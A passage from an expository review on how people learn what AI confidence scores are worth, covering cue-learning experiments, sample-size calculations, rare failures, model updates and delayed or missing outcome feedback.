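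The argument that artificial tasks are acceptable is a weak defence of any specific number, such as final accuracy or the number of trials, because these numbers depend on the mix of cases and on how informative the cues are. The argument also does not settle which of two displays is better if the answer depends on who is looking at them.

Failures are harder to interpret, because participants who fail at a stripped-down task may lack an ability or may lack information they would normally use. Zonca and colleagues' participants could hardly tell an adviser whose confidence was informative from one whose confidence was not. A moderator who can see what sort of post the AI gets wrong may do better than those participants. But she also has more to keep track of, and no experiment described so far shows whether the extra information or the extra load matters more.

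A simple task also can't reveal a process that the simplification has removed. Li and Steyvers removed the user's own judgment of the case.

### When the user judges the case as well

Suppose a moderator and an AI each judge 80 out of 100 posts correctly. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right about 64 posts and both wrong about 4, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time. But if the same posts tend to mislead them both, they might both be right about 72 posts and both wrong about 12. They would then be right only 86% of the time when they agree. They would also disagree on 16 posts instead of 32, so the moderator would get half as many warnings that something may be wrong. A researcher who simulates an AI and places its errors at random makes them unrelated to the moderator's errors, even if the real system would tend to be wrong about the same posts as the moderator.

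People may not notice that their own mistakes overlap with the AI's. *Better Learning With More Error*, by Little and Lewandowsky, calls the earlier evidence on whether people detect correlated features when they learn categories "overwhelmingly negative". Little and Lewandowsky found that people were more sensitive to such correlations when the feedback was probabilistic, which is somewhat encouraging because feedback on an AI's score is also probabilistic. Still, it is easier to get people to notice that two features of an object go together than to notice that their own mistakes coincide with a machine's.

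The AI's confidence can also change how confident users are in themselves. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 270 people eight facts about a person, such as age, occupation and years of education, and asked them to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and then 40 alone again, stating their confidence each time. The AI was right on 80% of its cases, with an average confidence of 80.4%. The participants' own predictions were right about 64% of the time, and their accuracy did not change significantly between the stages.

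In the middle stage, participants always gave their own prediction and confidence before they saw the AI's, so their self-confidence on a case couldn't reflect what the AI showed for that case. Even so, their average self-confidence moved towards the AI's average, and part of the change remained after the AI was gone. Li and colleagues found no significant difference between participants who took the AI's advice, those who worked with it as an equal and those who only watched it decide.

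Half the participants learned after every prediction whether it had been right, and this feedback reduced the shift. Without feedback, the gap between participants' self-confidence and the AI's shrank by about half a standard deviation in the middle stage, and most of that reduction lasted into the final stage. With feedback, the gap shrank by about a third of a standard deviation, and by the final stage it was no longer significantly smaller than at the start. Feedback probably helped by reminding people how often they were wrong. But the difference was small, and people who got feedback still shifted while they worked with the AI.

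The shift was harmful for most participants. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so moving towards the AI's confidence took theirs further from their actual accuracy. For the 25 who were overconfident and more confident than the AI, the same shift could bring their confidence closer to their accuracy. The correlation between participants' accuracy and their self-confidence started at a weak 0.17 and had almost disappeared by the final stage.

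Li and colleagues can't be sure that the AI's level of confidence caused the shift. Most participants started below 80%, so a general rise in self-confidence would have produced much the same result. Some people who started out more confident than the AI became less confident, which counts against a general rise, but no group worked with an AI that showed low confidence.

### One AI with three displays

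A later experiment, reported in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), did vary the AI's confidence. In it, 300 novices judged how likely it was that photographed white blood cells were blasts, immature cells that are a sign of cancer when there are too many. For the first 100 cells, participants saw the true answer after each judgment. For the next 100, they saw an AI's prediction instead. They then judged new cells with neither feedback nor AI.

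The AI was 94% accurate, and the researchers told participants so. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for that accuracy because the AI had been trained on human probability judgments. A second group saw the same predictions recalibrated to fit the AI's accuracy, so that over 80% of them were either 10% or below or 90% or above. A third group saw only the words "blast" or "non-blast".

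Only the group with the cautious, miscalibrated display became better calibrated once the AI was gone. Their calibration error, on a measure where zero is perfect, fell from .063 to .041, while the other groups' hardly changed. People in this group were still overconfident, but considerably less so. At first, when they gave a cell a 90% chance of being a blast, the true chance was about 65%. In the final test it was about 77%. These two figures come from the slopes of the researchers' fitted curves and ignore a slight lean towards "non-blast".

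Participants had not learned which cells deserved more doubt. Accuracy rose by three or four points in all three groups, and people who saw probabilities did not improve reliably more at separating blasts from other cells than people who saw only a category. The researchers also ran an exploratory analysis that removed the effect of any uniform change in caution, and found that very little improvement remained. Participants seem to have picked up only the AI's general level of caution. Zonca and colleagues' participants had similar trouble with their advisers' confidence.

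The experiment supports Li and colleagues' claim that an AI's level of confidence affects people's confidence in themselves, but it suggests that people don't simply drift towards whatever level they see. The recalibrated display did not make its viewers more certain, although they had room to become so. Nearly half of participants' early answers were at 10% or below or at 90% or above, compared with over 80% of that AI's answers. Viewers may not have become more certain because the first 100 cells had already shown them how often they were wrong, and the instructions had warned them about the consequences of confident errors.

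The advantage of the cautious display probably depends on how confident the learners already are. These novices were overconfident, so a cautious example improved their calibration. The same display might worsen the calibration of users who were already too cautious. By the test that applies to simple tasks, the finding that displayed confidence can change self-confidence is more likely to hold at work than the ranking of the three displays.

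Neither experiment measured whether people learned how likely the AI was to be right at a given confidence score. While working with the AI, the blood-cell participants never saw whether it was right. Someone could copy its low confidence without knowing that when this system reported "70%", it was right much more than 70% of the time.

### Real images on a laboratory schedule

The photographs came from patients' blood smears at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, and three specialists had agreed on what each cell was. This task is much closer to hospital work than judging clouds of dots, but the conditions for learning from experience were still those of a laboratory. Half the cells were blasts, and participants knew this. They saw one cell at a time, with no information about the patient, and were told the correct answer immediately after each of the first 100. They finished in about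 an hour and could win four dollars. The study also left out cells on which the specialists would disagree, where people might most want advice. The participants were not practising clinicians, so how clinicians use AI scores needs to be studied separately.

In Hammond's terms, the experiment's content was fairly representative, but its formal properties, such as how often the AI was wrong and how often participants learned the outcome, were not. These properties may matter more for cue learning. An experiment with coloured dots might reveal more about how a radiologist learns to read a score, despite looking nothing like medicine, if the AI were wrong on one trial in twenty and participants learned the outcome of one trial in ten.

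An experiment can use a real AI and still be artificial. Li and colleagues trained a working model on real income data, but they picked the 40 cases for the middle stage by hand so that the model would be right on exactly 32 of them and its average confidence would match that accuracy. The participants therefore saw a selected set of cases on which the model was almost perfectly calibrated on average.

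*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people follow an AI when it is right and resist it when it is wrong. Seven simulated the AI, 20 used novices, and about 45% gave participants tasks unrelated to their expertise. In 20 studies, at least some participants had to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's advice, which makes the advice's influence easy to measure. A moderator who sees the post and the score together never makes a first decision uninfluenced by the score.

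The number of simulated AIs is probably less of a problem for understanding learning than what the studies measured. Raees and Papangelis found that most studies measured reliance separately for each encounter with the AI, and that there is little research on how reliance develops over time. An average across separate encounters can be the same for someone who read the confidence score correctly from the start and someone who began badly and learned.

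## How many cases does it take to learn what a score is worth?

Li and Steyvers's participants learned from 50 cases. At work, 50 cases may take an hour or half a year. One objection to the laboratory results is that people at work see too few informative cases to learn from. Whether they see enough depends on what they have to learn about the score and how often they learn a case's outcome. Simple statistics can give rough estimates of both.

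### Finding a gap of ten points

Suppose that a program's outputs marked 90% are right only 80% of the time. A moderator who knows the outcomes of ten such outputs will have seen two errors on average, compared with one if the score were calibrated. Ten outcomes are too few to distinguish the two reliably, because there would be two or more errors about 26% of the time with a calibrated score, and at most one error about 38% of the time with the overconfident score.

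A statistician would choose the number of cases so that two mistakes are unlikely. The usual standard allows a 5% chance of calling the score wrong when it is calibrated (the 5% level) and demands an 80% chance of noticing the gap when it exists (80% power). If p₀ is the accuracy that the score implies and p₁ is the actual accuracy, the number of cases needed is roughly:

n = [1.96 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

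The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on a bell curve for the 5% level and 80% power. The square roots measure how much single outcomes vary by chance. With p₀ = 0.9 and p₁ = 0.8, the formula gives about 86 cases. Among 86 outputs, the moderator would see on average about 17 errors instead of 9.

| Actual accuracy of outputs marked 90% | Cases needed in that band |
|---|---|
| 85% | 316 |
| 80% | 86 |
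| 70% | 24 |
| 60% | 12 |

The formula is less exact for the smallest numbers, but it shows that small gaps take far more cases to find than large ones, because it divides by the square of the gap. A ten-point gap also takes more cases to find in the middle of the scale than near the ends. For example, it takes about 191 cases to notice that outputs marked 60% are right only half the time.

An error is more informative than a right output. An error is twice as likely at a true accuracy of 80% as at 90%, so each one doubles the odds that the score is overconfident. A right output lowers those odds by only a ninth, and it takes about six to cancel one error. In Li and Steyvers's experiment, by contrast, an overconfident "60%" was wrong about 99 times in 100, so a handful of cases was enough to show that it did not mean 60%.

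Users don't have to meet a statistician's standard. Someone who accepts being right four times in five, whether or not the score is calibrated, needs only about 35 cases. But the formula assumes that people keep a perfect tally, and their beliefs about an AI often barely change. In the ten-trial tasks that Biswas and colleagues reanalyzed, 76.4% of the changes in stated belief were smaller than five percentage points. The figure of 86 is best read as a measure of the evidence in the cases, and some people will need more cases than that.

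It also counts only the cases in one score band. If one output in ten has a score of about 90%, the moderator has to learn the outcomes of about 860 outputs to get 86 in that band. She needs that many only if she learns about each band separately. If every score is ten points too high, every case is evidence of the same fault, and fewer than 200 cases in all would reveal it. People seem to generalise in this way, since Li and Steyvers's model describes their participants well with one baseline and one slope for the whole scale. However, someone who generalises may miss a fault that affects only one band.

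### From cases to working time

The next table converts these numbers into working time. The case rates are illustrations, not measurements of real jobs. The table assumes a five-day week without holidays and that the person learns the outcome of every case, which few people do.

| Illustrative job | Cases with a known outcome | Time to 50 cases | Time to 860 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderator judging short posts | 500 a day | Under an hour | Less than 2 days |
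| Radiologist reading X-rays | 50 a day | 1 day | About 3½ weeks |
| Analyst checking fraud alerts | 10 a day | 1 week | About 17 weeks |
| Caseworker assessing full files | 2 a day | 5 weeks | About 20 months |
| Specialist in a rare disease | 2 a week | 25 weeks | More than 8 years |

The objection therefore applies well to the specialist but poorly to the moderator, who may see more cases in a day than most cue-learning experiments contain. If she learned the outcome of only one post in a hundred, she would still have 860 outcomes in about 34 weeks. Her difficulty would then be that most outcomes are missing, which is a different problem from having too few cases.

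The time it takes to notice that a score is wrong depends as much on the size of the error as on the job. If one output in ten is marked 90%, the specialist could find out within about a year that those outputs are right only 60% of the time. If they were right 85% of the time, she might work with the system for decades without noticing the difference. That may not matter much to her, because a gap that is hard to detect is often too small to change what she should do. Small gaps matter more when the score is high. If outputs marked 99.9% are right 99.5% of the time, the gap is less than half a point, but there are five times as many errors as the score implies.

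### Failures that most users have not seen

Suppose an AI system fails on one case in 200. The chance that a user sees no failures in the first 50 cases is 0.995^50, or 78%, so most users would see a perfect record even if they learned every outcome. The other 22% would see at least one failure in 50, which is at least four times the true rate.

By statisticians' rule of three, if n cases pass without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If the rate were 3/n, n cases would pass without a failure only about 5% of the time. A user with 50 clean cases can therefore rule out a failure rate above 6%, but not one of 5%, which is ten times the true rate. She would need about 600 clean cases to rule out a rate above one in 200. At the rates in the table, the moderator would see 600 cases in a little over a day, and the specialist would need almost six years.

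Few users will do this calculation, so it matters how people treat rare events they know only from experience. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students choices between gambles. Half of the students read the payoffs and their probabilities. The other half saw two buttons on a screen and could press each as often as they liked to see a payoff drawn at random. They then chose one button for a draw with real money. Each student did three of the six problems.

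The problem most like relying on an AI that seldom fails offered a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble had a slightly larger expected loss, 3.2 points. It was taken by 36% of the students who read the probabilities and 72% of those who had learned from the buttons. People who learned from experience acted as if the rare loss mattered less than its probability warranted. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average, in the direction expected if people who learn from experience give rare outcomes too little weight.

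Much of the difference came from what the students happened to see. They typically pressed the two buttons only 15 times in total per problem. In the problem with the large loss, 12 of the 25 students saw the loss less often than its probability implied, and all 12 took the gamble. Of the 13 who saw the loss at least as often as its probability implied, six (46%) took the gamble. That is not far from the 36% among the readers, though the numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion.

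A larger analysis found a smaller effect. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled 80 data sets with more than 45,000 decisions from experience. The average gap between decisions from experience and decisions from stated probabilities was 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the measure. When people could choose how much to sample, they drew a median of 20 payoffs before deciding, and in 36% of trials they never saw at least one possible payoff. Small samples also made the choice look easier than it was. The average payoffs that people saw typically differed by about 40% between options, compared with 19% in decisions from stated probabilities.

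The difficulty may persist even for a moderator with thousands of cases, whose sample would be large enough to contain the failures. Wulff and colleagues picked out trials in which the payoffs had appeared about as often as their true probabilities implied, and a gap remained in five of the six problems with enough such trials.

The cause of the remaining gap is less certain. Hertwig and colleagues suggested that people give more weight to recent draws, which seldom include a rare event. In their data, the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of choices and the first half 59%. But of the 21 studies of this effect that Wulff and colleagues count, ten found it, nine found none and two found the opposite. The effect also depended on whether people could decide when to stop sampling. People at work usually can't stop the cases coming when they feel ready to decide, so recent draws may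 have less extra weight there.

The gap was about 20 points when one option was safe, but when both were risky, it nearly vanished on one of the two measures and shrank considerably on the other. A moderator who can settle a doubtful post by looking up a clear rule has a nearly safe alternative to accepting the AI's output. A radiologist whose own reading may also be wrong is choosing between two risky options, so there is less reason to expect her to underweight the AI's rare failures.

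These were also choices between gambles, and most of the participants sampled without cost before a single decision. People who work with AI decide repeatedly and see the results as they go. Barron and Erev used a design closer to this in 2003, with a payoff after every choice. Hertwig and colleagues report that 63% of Barron and Erev's participants chose an 80% chance of $4 over a certain $3, compared with 20% in an older study that stated the probabilities. The tendency to underweight rare events therefore seems likely to carry over to work with AI, at least where people have a safe alternative, but its size could be quite different.

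### What shortens the learning

Prior knowledge can replace a great many cases. The ideal that Biswas and colleagues used to judge belief changes shows how many. If a person starts with a belief p₀ that counts as much as S imagined cases, then after c right outputs and f wrong ones the belief should be:

p = (S · p₀ + c) / (S + c + f)

Suppose a user believes at first that outputs marked 90% are right 90% of the time. If she gives this belief the weight of ten observed cases, then after seeing 86 outputs, 80% of them right, she should believe the accuracy is about 81%. If she gives it the weight of 100 cases, she should still believe it is about 85%. Her belief should have moved halfway towards the observed accuracy once she has seen as many cases as her first belief was worth. A strong first belief therefore saves time only if it is right, because a wrong one takes more cases to correct.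 If the hospital tells her on the first day that outputs marked 90% were right 80% of the time in its own tests, and she believes it, she has little left to learn.

Users can also pool their records. If 50 people use the system that fails once in 200 cases, and each has seen 50 cases, about 39 of them have never seen a failure. Together they have seen 2,500 cases and about 12 failures. A shared log could therefore reveal within days a failure that most individuals would not see for months. However, someone has to record the AI's output, its score and the outcome, and the users need to work with the same version of the system on similar cases. If a log mixes cases from two hospitals with different patients, the average may be wrong for both.

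A pooled record would give users a description instead of more experience. Such descriptions are a form of cognitive feedback, which helped in the older cue-learning experiments but did little for Zonca and colleagues' participants when they had to combine advice with their own judgment. A description may also change the direction of people's mistakes. In Hertwig and colleagues' experiment, the students who read the probabilities chose as if rare events were more likely than they were. A user who reads that the AI fails once in 200 cases might therefore check more often than the failures justify. Checking too often is probably better than checking too rarely when a failure would do serious harm and a check takes little effort.

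### What makes users start again

These calculations hold only if the score keeps its meaning while the user is learning it. An update to the AI can suddenly change that meaning, so what users have learned may become wrong even if the update makes the AI more accurate.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the invented example of a doctor whose AI system predicts which patients will return to hospital. She has learned over a year that she can trust it on elderly patients, so she no longer checks its predictions for them. The developer then replaces the system with a version that is 98% accurate instead of 95%, but makes mistakes on elderly patients. If a fifth of her patients are elderly and all the errors fall on them, the new version is wrong about one elderly patient in ten.

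In a game that tested the idea, online workers labelled 150 objects as defective or not with an AI called Marvin. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first and made mistakes on objects with a certain combination of visible features, such as blue squares. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. Always accepting Marvin's answer also earned nothing on average, so workers could make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

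After 75 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some workers the update only removed errors, so Marvin might fail on small blue squares instead of all blue squares. These workers earned more than they would have without the update. For others the update also introduced new errors, and they did worse than they would have without it because they had to learn again when to trust Marvin.

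The game is old for AI research and did not use a confidence score, so it doesn't show how long people take to relearn one. Its errors followed a simple rule, which is easier to relearn than a drop from 90% to 80% accuracy in one score band. But the loss arose because people acted on what they had learned about the earlier version, and that should happen with scores too. The nurses in the 1965 experiment were similarly slow to relearn which cues mattered after a swap.

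It is harder to say how often real updates cause this problem. Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of models to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, the first on 200 examples and the second on 5,000. The second model was more accurate in every pair, but it was right on only 40% to 76% of the cases the first had got right. An update to a mature product would probably change less than this 25-fold increase in training data did. Bansal and colleagues also showed that developers can keep more of the old right answers by penalising new errors during training, often with little loss of accuracy at first.

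Users may not notice that they need to start again. *Assessing Policy Updates*, a 2025 paper on systems that learn from their users' feedback, cites research by Zhang and colleagues in which people often kept trusting an AI after an update made it worse. The paper also cites work by Pareek and colleagues, who found that just telling people about an update can help repair trust after failures. That is useful if the new version deserves more trust, but a notice alone gives users no evidence that it does.

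A notice can still help people learn, because they then know which of their experience is out of date. Suppose a user has seen 500 outputs marked 90%, of which 90% were right, and an update lowers the accuracy of such outputs to 80%. If she treats old and new cases alike, after 86 new ones she will still put the accuracy at about 89%. If she knows about the update and counts her old experience as only ten cases, she will put it at about 81%. Long experience makes an unannounced change harder to learn. Giving more weight to recent cases would help here, though the same habit leads people to neglect rare failures while a system stays the same.

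A change in the mix of cases can alter what a score means, just as an update to the AI can, and usually nobody announces it. Users then need new cases to learn from, and the old ones can mislead them.

People can therefore learn what a score is worth from their own work only if they collect enough cases before the system or the cases change. If a new version came out every six months, the radiologist in the table would have several months to use what she had learned about the 90% band. The caseworker and the specialist would not see enough cases on their own and would have to rely on pooled records or on tests by someone else. Even the moderator, with 500 posts a day, would run short of cases for some scores. If only one post in a thousand fell into a band, she would need 172 working days to collect 86 of them, and the next version would arrive before then.

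## What happens to learning when outcomes arrive late or never?

A caseworker who assesses two files a day needs about 20 months to collect 860 outcomes, even if she learns each one as soon as she decides. In cue-learning experiments, the outcome nearly always appears at once, but at work the wait depends on what the AI predicts. A hospital knows within weeks whether a patient has come back, while a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. If nobody complains about a post, there may never be a ruling on whether it was hate speech. The decision can also hide the outcome, since a bank that refuses a loan can't learn whether the applicant would have repaid it.

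Most experiments on late feedback use delays of seconds.

### A delay of a few seconds

In *Delayed feedback effects on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, Maddox, Ashby and Bohil (2003) compared immediate and delayed feedback in two kinds of task. In a rule-based task, people can put the correct rule into words, such as "large figures belong in category A". In an information-integration task, they have to combine two features in a way that is hard to put into words. Delaying feedback made no difference to accuracy in the rule-based task, but lowered it in the information-integration task because more people used simple rules that did not fit.

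Feedback delays of only a few seconds can impair some kinds of learning. According to *A computational model of the temporal dynamics of plasticity in procedural learning* (Valentin, Maddox and Ashby, 2014), information-integration learning works best when feedback comes after half a second and is much worse at delays of 2.5 seconds or more. Rule-based learning holds up at every delay up to ten seconds.

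One explanation is that different parts of the brain learn from immediate and delayed feedback. Foerde and Shohamy (2011), in *Feedback timing modulates brain systems for learning in humans*, found that people with Parkinson's disease, which disrupts a brain region called the striatum, learned poorly from immediate feedback but not from feedback delayed by a few seconds. Scans of healthy people showed activity in the striatum when feedback was immediate and in the hippocampus, which supports memory for particular events, when it was delayed. Healthy participants also remembered the events with delayed feedback better. Later research, such as *Motivational Biases in Go and Nogo Learning From Immediate Versus Delayed Feedback*, treats the two systems as only partly separate.

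The behavioural results depend heavily on details of the task. Smith, Boomer and colleagues withheld feedback until the end of a block of trials (*Deferred feedback sharply dissociates implicit and explicit category learning*). Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) repeated and extended their experiment (*The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning*). Students sorted 600 figures into two categories. Some heard a high tone after each right answer and a low tone after each wrong one. Others heard the tones only after every six figures, with all the high tones first, so they knew how many of the six they had got right but not which ones. The table shows accuracy over the last 100 figures.

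| Figures | What decided the category | Tones after each figure | Tones after every six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles of dots | Size alone | 85% | 84% |
| Rectangles of dots | Size and density, hard to put into words | 82% | 71% |
| Rectangles of dots | Size and density, easy to put into words | 76% | 72% |
| Lines | Length and angle, easy to put into words | 82% | 74% |

These averages leave out students who were still close to guessing at the end. The deferred-feedback group had more of these students, so the table understates the harm. Even so, when the figures were lines, deferral clearly hurt learning of a two-feature rule that people could put into words. When the figures were rectangles of dots, the drop was small enough to be due to chance, both in this experiment and in a repeat.

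Other results also depend on the details of the experiment. Ell, Ing and Maddox (2009), in *Criterial Noise Effects on Rule-Based Category Learning*, found that delayed feedback did impair rule-based learning when the task heavily loaded working memory. In a Chinese study of feedback delay and visual masks, *反馈延迟与掩蔽类型对知觉类别学习的影响*, a three-second delay impaired information-integration learning when the mask was a striped pattern but not when it was plain black.

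An AI confidence score on its own is like the size of a rectangle, in that it is a single feature that points in one direction. People might therefore still learn to use it when outcomes arrive after a short delay, or as a tally instead of one by one. Combining the score with one's own reading of a case is more like the tasks in which learning suffered.

But we can infer little about delays of months from delays of seconds. Rule-based learning probably survives a ten-second delay because the learner still has the case and her answer in mind. After ten weeks and several hundred other cases, she no longer does. The harm from a 2.5-second delay is also a poor guide to longer delays, because it seems to come from a fast brain process that could never link a decision to an outcome months later. Over months, learning has to rely on long-term memory or written records.

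### What people need to remember

In Li and Steyvers's model, someone who has forgotten the displayed score can't adjust her confidence sensitivity, because the size of that adjustment depends on the score. She can still adjust her baseline trust, which depends only on the outcome and on how far she believed the AI. A moderator who hears in June that the AI was wrong about a post in March, but no longer knows whether it showed 60% or 95%, can therefore learn something about how accurate the AI is overall but nothing about how informative its scores are. If the outcome arrives with the AI's original output and score, this problem largely disappears.

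A long wait also gives other causes time to affect the outcome. Jones and colleagues point out that the result of a job application or a business decision depends on many things besides the advice, so a failure may be weak evidence about the adviser. People then need more cases to learn as much about the adviser.

Research on memory for facts is more favourable to delayed feedback. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* (Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues, 2023) reviews how tests can help physicians keep their knowledge. In laboratory studies, feedback that came hours or days after a test was often more effective than immediate feedback, or at least no worse. One suggested reason is that people who have to wait learn to monitor themselves. In classrooms, immediate feedback worked better, perhaps because busy students ignored feedback once they had moved on to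 other things. Fraundorf and colleagues think delay may suit physicians, who have good reason to attend to feedback, but they say this still needs to be tested in medicine.

These findings concern questions with a fixed answer. A physician who writes the wrong dose on a test and reads the right one two days later has all the information she needs, and the delay may help her remember it. But a single outcome can't show how reliable a confidence score is, because even a calibrated 90% score is wrong one time in ten. To judge that, a user has to remember and combine many outcomes.

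Fraundorf and colleagues also report that telling learners only whether they were right has little or no benefit, whereas giving them the correct answer helps. A user learns from an outcome only whether the AI was right. The equivalent of the correct answer would be a statement such as "outputs marked 90% were right 80% of the time", which a pooled record could supply.

Memory may also distort what people conclude from late outcomes. When learners discover that an answer they were very confident in was wrong, they tend to remember the correction especially well. This helps with learning facts, because people are more likely to correct the errors they were most sure of. With AI scores, a user might remember the high-scoring answers that were wrong, forget the many that were right, and come to trust high scores too little. None of these studies tested this with AI scores, and the effect would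 counteract the tendency to neglect rare failures.

### Decisions made before the first outcome

Even a user with perfect memory has to keep deciding while she waits. If she handles r cases a day and outcomes take D days, the number of decisions she makes before the first outcome is:

N = r · D

Suppose an analyst checks ten fraud alerts a day and learns after 12 weeks, or 60 working days, whether each alert was fraud. She makes 600 decisions before she learns the outcome of the first. If the AI's high scores are badly overconfident, that error can affect all 600, however quickly she would learn from outcomes.

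She also needs longer to collect evidence because of the delay. She has 860 outcomes after 146 working days instead of 86, and by then she has made 1,460 decisions.

If the system changes in the meantime, some of the evidence arrives too late to use. Suppose a new version comes out every six months, or 130 working days. Only cases from the first 70 days of a version have outcomes before the next one replaces it. That gives her 700 outcomes. If one output in ten has a score of about 90%, she has 70 outcomes in that band, fewer than the 86 needed to detect a ten-point gap reliably. If outcomes took six months or longer, they would all be for versions no longer in use.

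The analyst's employer could avoid much of the wait by running each new version of the AI on old alerts whose outcomes it already knows. She could then judge a few hundred of them using the AI's scores and see the true outcome after each one, as in a cue-learning experiment. What she learned would apply to new alerts only if they resembled the old ones, which they may not, because fraudsters change their methods.

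### When no outcomes come

The best evidence on outcomes that never arrive comes from Jones and colleagues' experiments with reasoning questions. In the third experiment, with 420 students, the AI assistant was right on either all or none of the first four questions, and randomly chosen students saw the correct answer after each question. Half of the students had no conversation and read only a one-line hint that named an answer.

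The fifth question tested what the students had learned about the assistant. For each student, it was the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always supported the wrong answer. The table shows how many students switched to that answer.

| Advice | Correct answers shown | Assistant right four times before | Assistant wrong four times before |
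|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

The students clearly distinguished a good record from a bad one only when they received feedback. Without feedback, their apparent preference for the unhelpful assistant (48% against 38%) could easily be due to chance. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students were unsure about the fifth question, and they followed the assistant's answer 90% of the time if it had been right four times and 89% if it had been wrong four times.

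Some students gave up correct answers even though they had received feedback. Those most likely to do so had seen the assistant be right four times in a row. Learning its record well had made them more vulnerable to its first error. A moderator who has seen only an AI's successes is in the same position when it first fails.

Students without feedback could often sense that a particular claim was wrong. In the first four conversations, when they initially disagreed with the assistant, it convinced them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. But doubting one answer did not make them more cautious about the next. Readers of one-line hints did not have these doubts. They switched to the hint's answer 25% of the time when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. The students seem to have noticed errors by questioning the assistant's arguments, which people who see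 only a confidence score cannot do.

The hints are the part of the experiment most like an AI output with a score, but the resemblance is limited because every hint sounded equally certain. Students could learn only how far to trust the assistant in general, and Jones and colleagues did not test whether people can learn how much to trust different levels of confidence. Students also had only four earlier answers to learn from. However, the random assignment makes it likely that the correct answers themselves caused the difference, and people who can't tell an assistant that is always right from one that is always wrong would probably find the much finer differences between scores no easier to learn.

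### How often researchers provide outcomes

Many studies of people working with AI leave out outcome feedback, which affects what readers can conclude about learning from their results. In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis of 74 studies that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Showing the AI's confidence did not change this.

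Berger, Burton and colleagues (*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, 2026) went back to the same studies and recorded whether participants had a chance to learn. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave outcome feedback in the main task. Participants typically worked through 30 trials in a single session, without practice. All the studies took place in artificial settings. Berger and colleagues also cite a review of 124 other studies of decisions made with AI, six of which gave outcome feedback.

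They then compared the studies with and without feedback using Hedges' g, which here measures how far the combination beat the better of the two alone, in standard deviations. A negative value means the combination did worse.

| Studies | With outcome feedback | Without outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| AI explained its output | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

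The brackets give the range in which each value lies with 95% probability, according to the statistical model. Across all the studies, neither value differs credibly from zero. The estimated difference between them is 0.34 (range −0.01 to 0.69), and the evidence for an effect of feedback outweighs the evidence against it by only about 2.4 to 1.

A more basic reason for caution is that none of the 74 studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others to compare them. The ten studies with feedback also differed from the rest in other ways, such as their tasks and AI systems, and any of these differences might explain the result. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the study features that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered, and the direction of the result stayed the same, but this can't rule out features that nobody recorded. The experiment with the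 reasoning questions is stronger evidence that feedback matters, because it assigned feedback at random.

The evidence that feedback makes a difference is much stronger, at about 21 to 1, in studies where the AI explained its output, though only 24 results came from conditions with both feedback and explanations. Where the AI gave no explanation, the data leaned slightly towards feedback making no difference. This is relevant to confidence scores because a score alone does not explain the AI's output.

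The average may also hide learning, because only three of the ten studies with feedback looked at how people's use of the AI changed over the trials. The benefit of feedback could therefore be larger than the average. Berger and colleagues examined three studies for which they had data on every trial, and found that people came to follow a better AI only when they had informative signals.

### Agreement as a substitute

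People who never learn outcomes can still compare the AI's answers with their own. Jones and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Pescetelli and Yeung in which people told good advisers from bad ones without feedback, apparently because they trusted advisers who confidently agreed with them. This could not have worked in the experiments with the reasoning questions, because each student had answered two of the first four questions correctly and two incorrectly. An assistant that was always right and one that was always wrong therefore each agreed with the student twice. Agreement is often more informative for real users, so they may do better than those students.

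How much agreement reveals depends on how good the user is. Suppose that the answer is yes or no, the user is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and their errors are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

share of agreement = h · a + (1 − h) · (1 − a) = (1 − h) + (2h − 1) · a

The factor 2h − 1 measures how strongly agreement responds to the AI's accuracy. It is 1 when the user is always right, which makes agreement as informative as the true outcome, and 0 when she is right half the time, because she then agrees with every AI equally often. The table compares an AI that is right 90% of the time with one that is right 70% of the time. The last column again uses a 5% significance level and 80% power.

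| User is right | Agreement with the 90% AI | Agreement with the 70% AI | Cases needed to notice the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 70% | 24 |
| 95% | 86% | 68% | 36 |
| 80% | 74% | 62% | 112 |
| 60% | 58% | 54% | About 1,200 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | No number is enough |

A moderator who is right about 80% of posts therefore needs nearly five times as many cases as she would with true outcomes. She needs fewer if she learns only from posts she is sure about. If she is right about 95% of those, she needs only 36. This works only if her confidence is a good guide to her accuracy, and in Li and colleagues' experiment with income predictions the two were barely related. The table also applies to late outcomes that are sometimes wrong. If appeal rulings are right 95% of the time and their errors are unrelated to the AI's, the second row applies to a user who learns from them.

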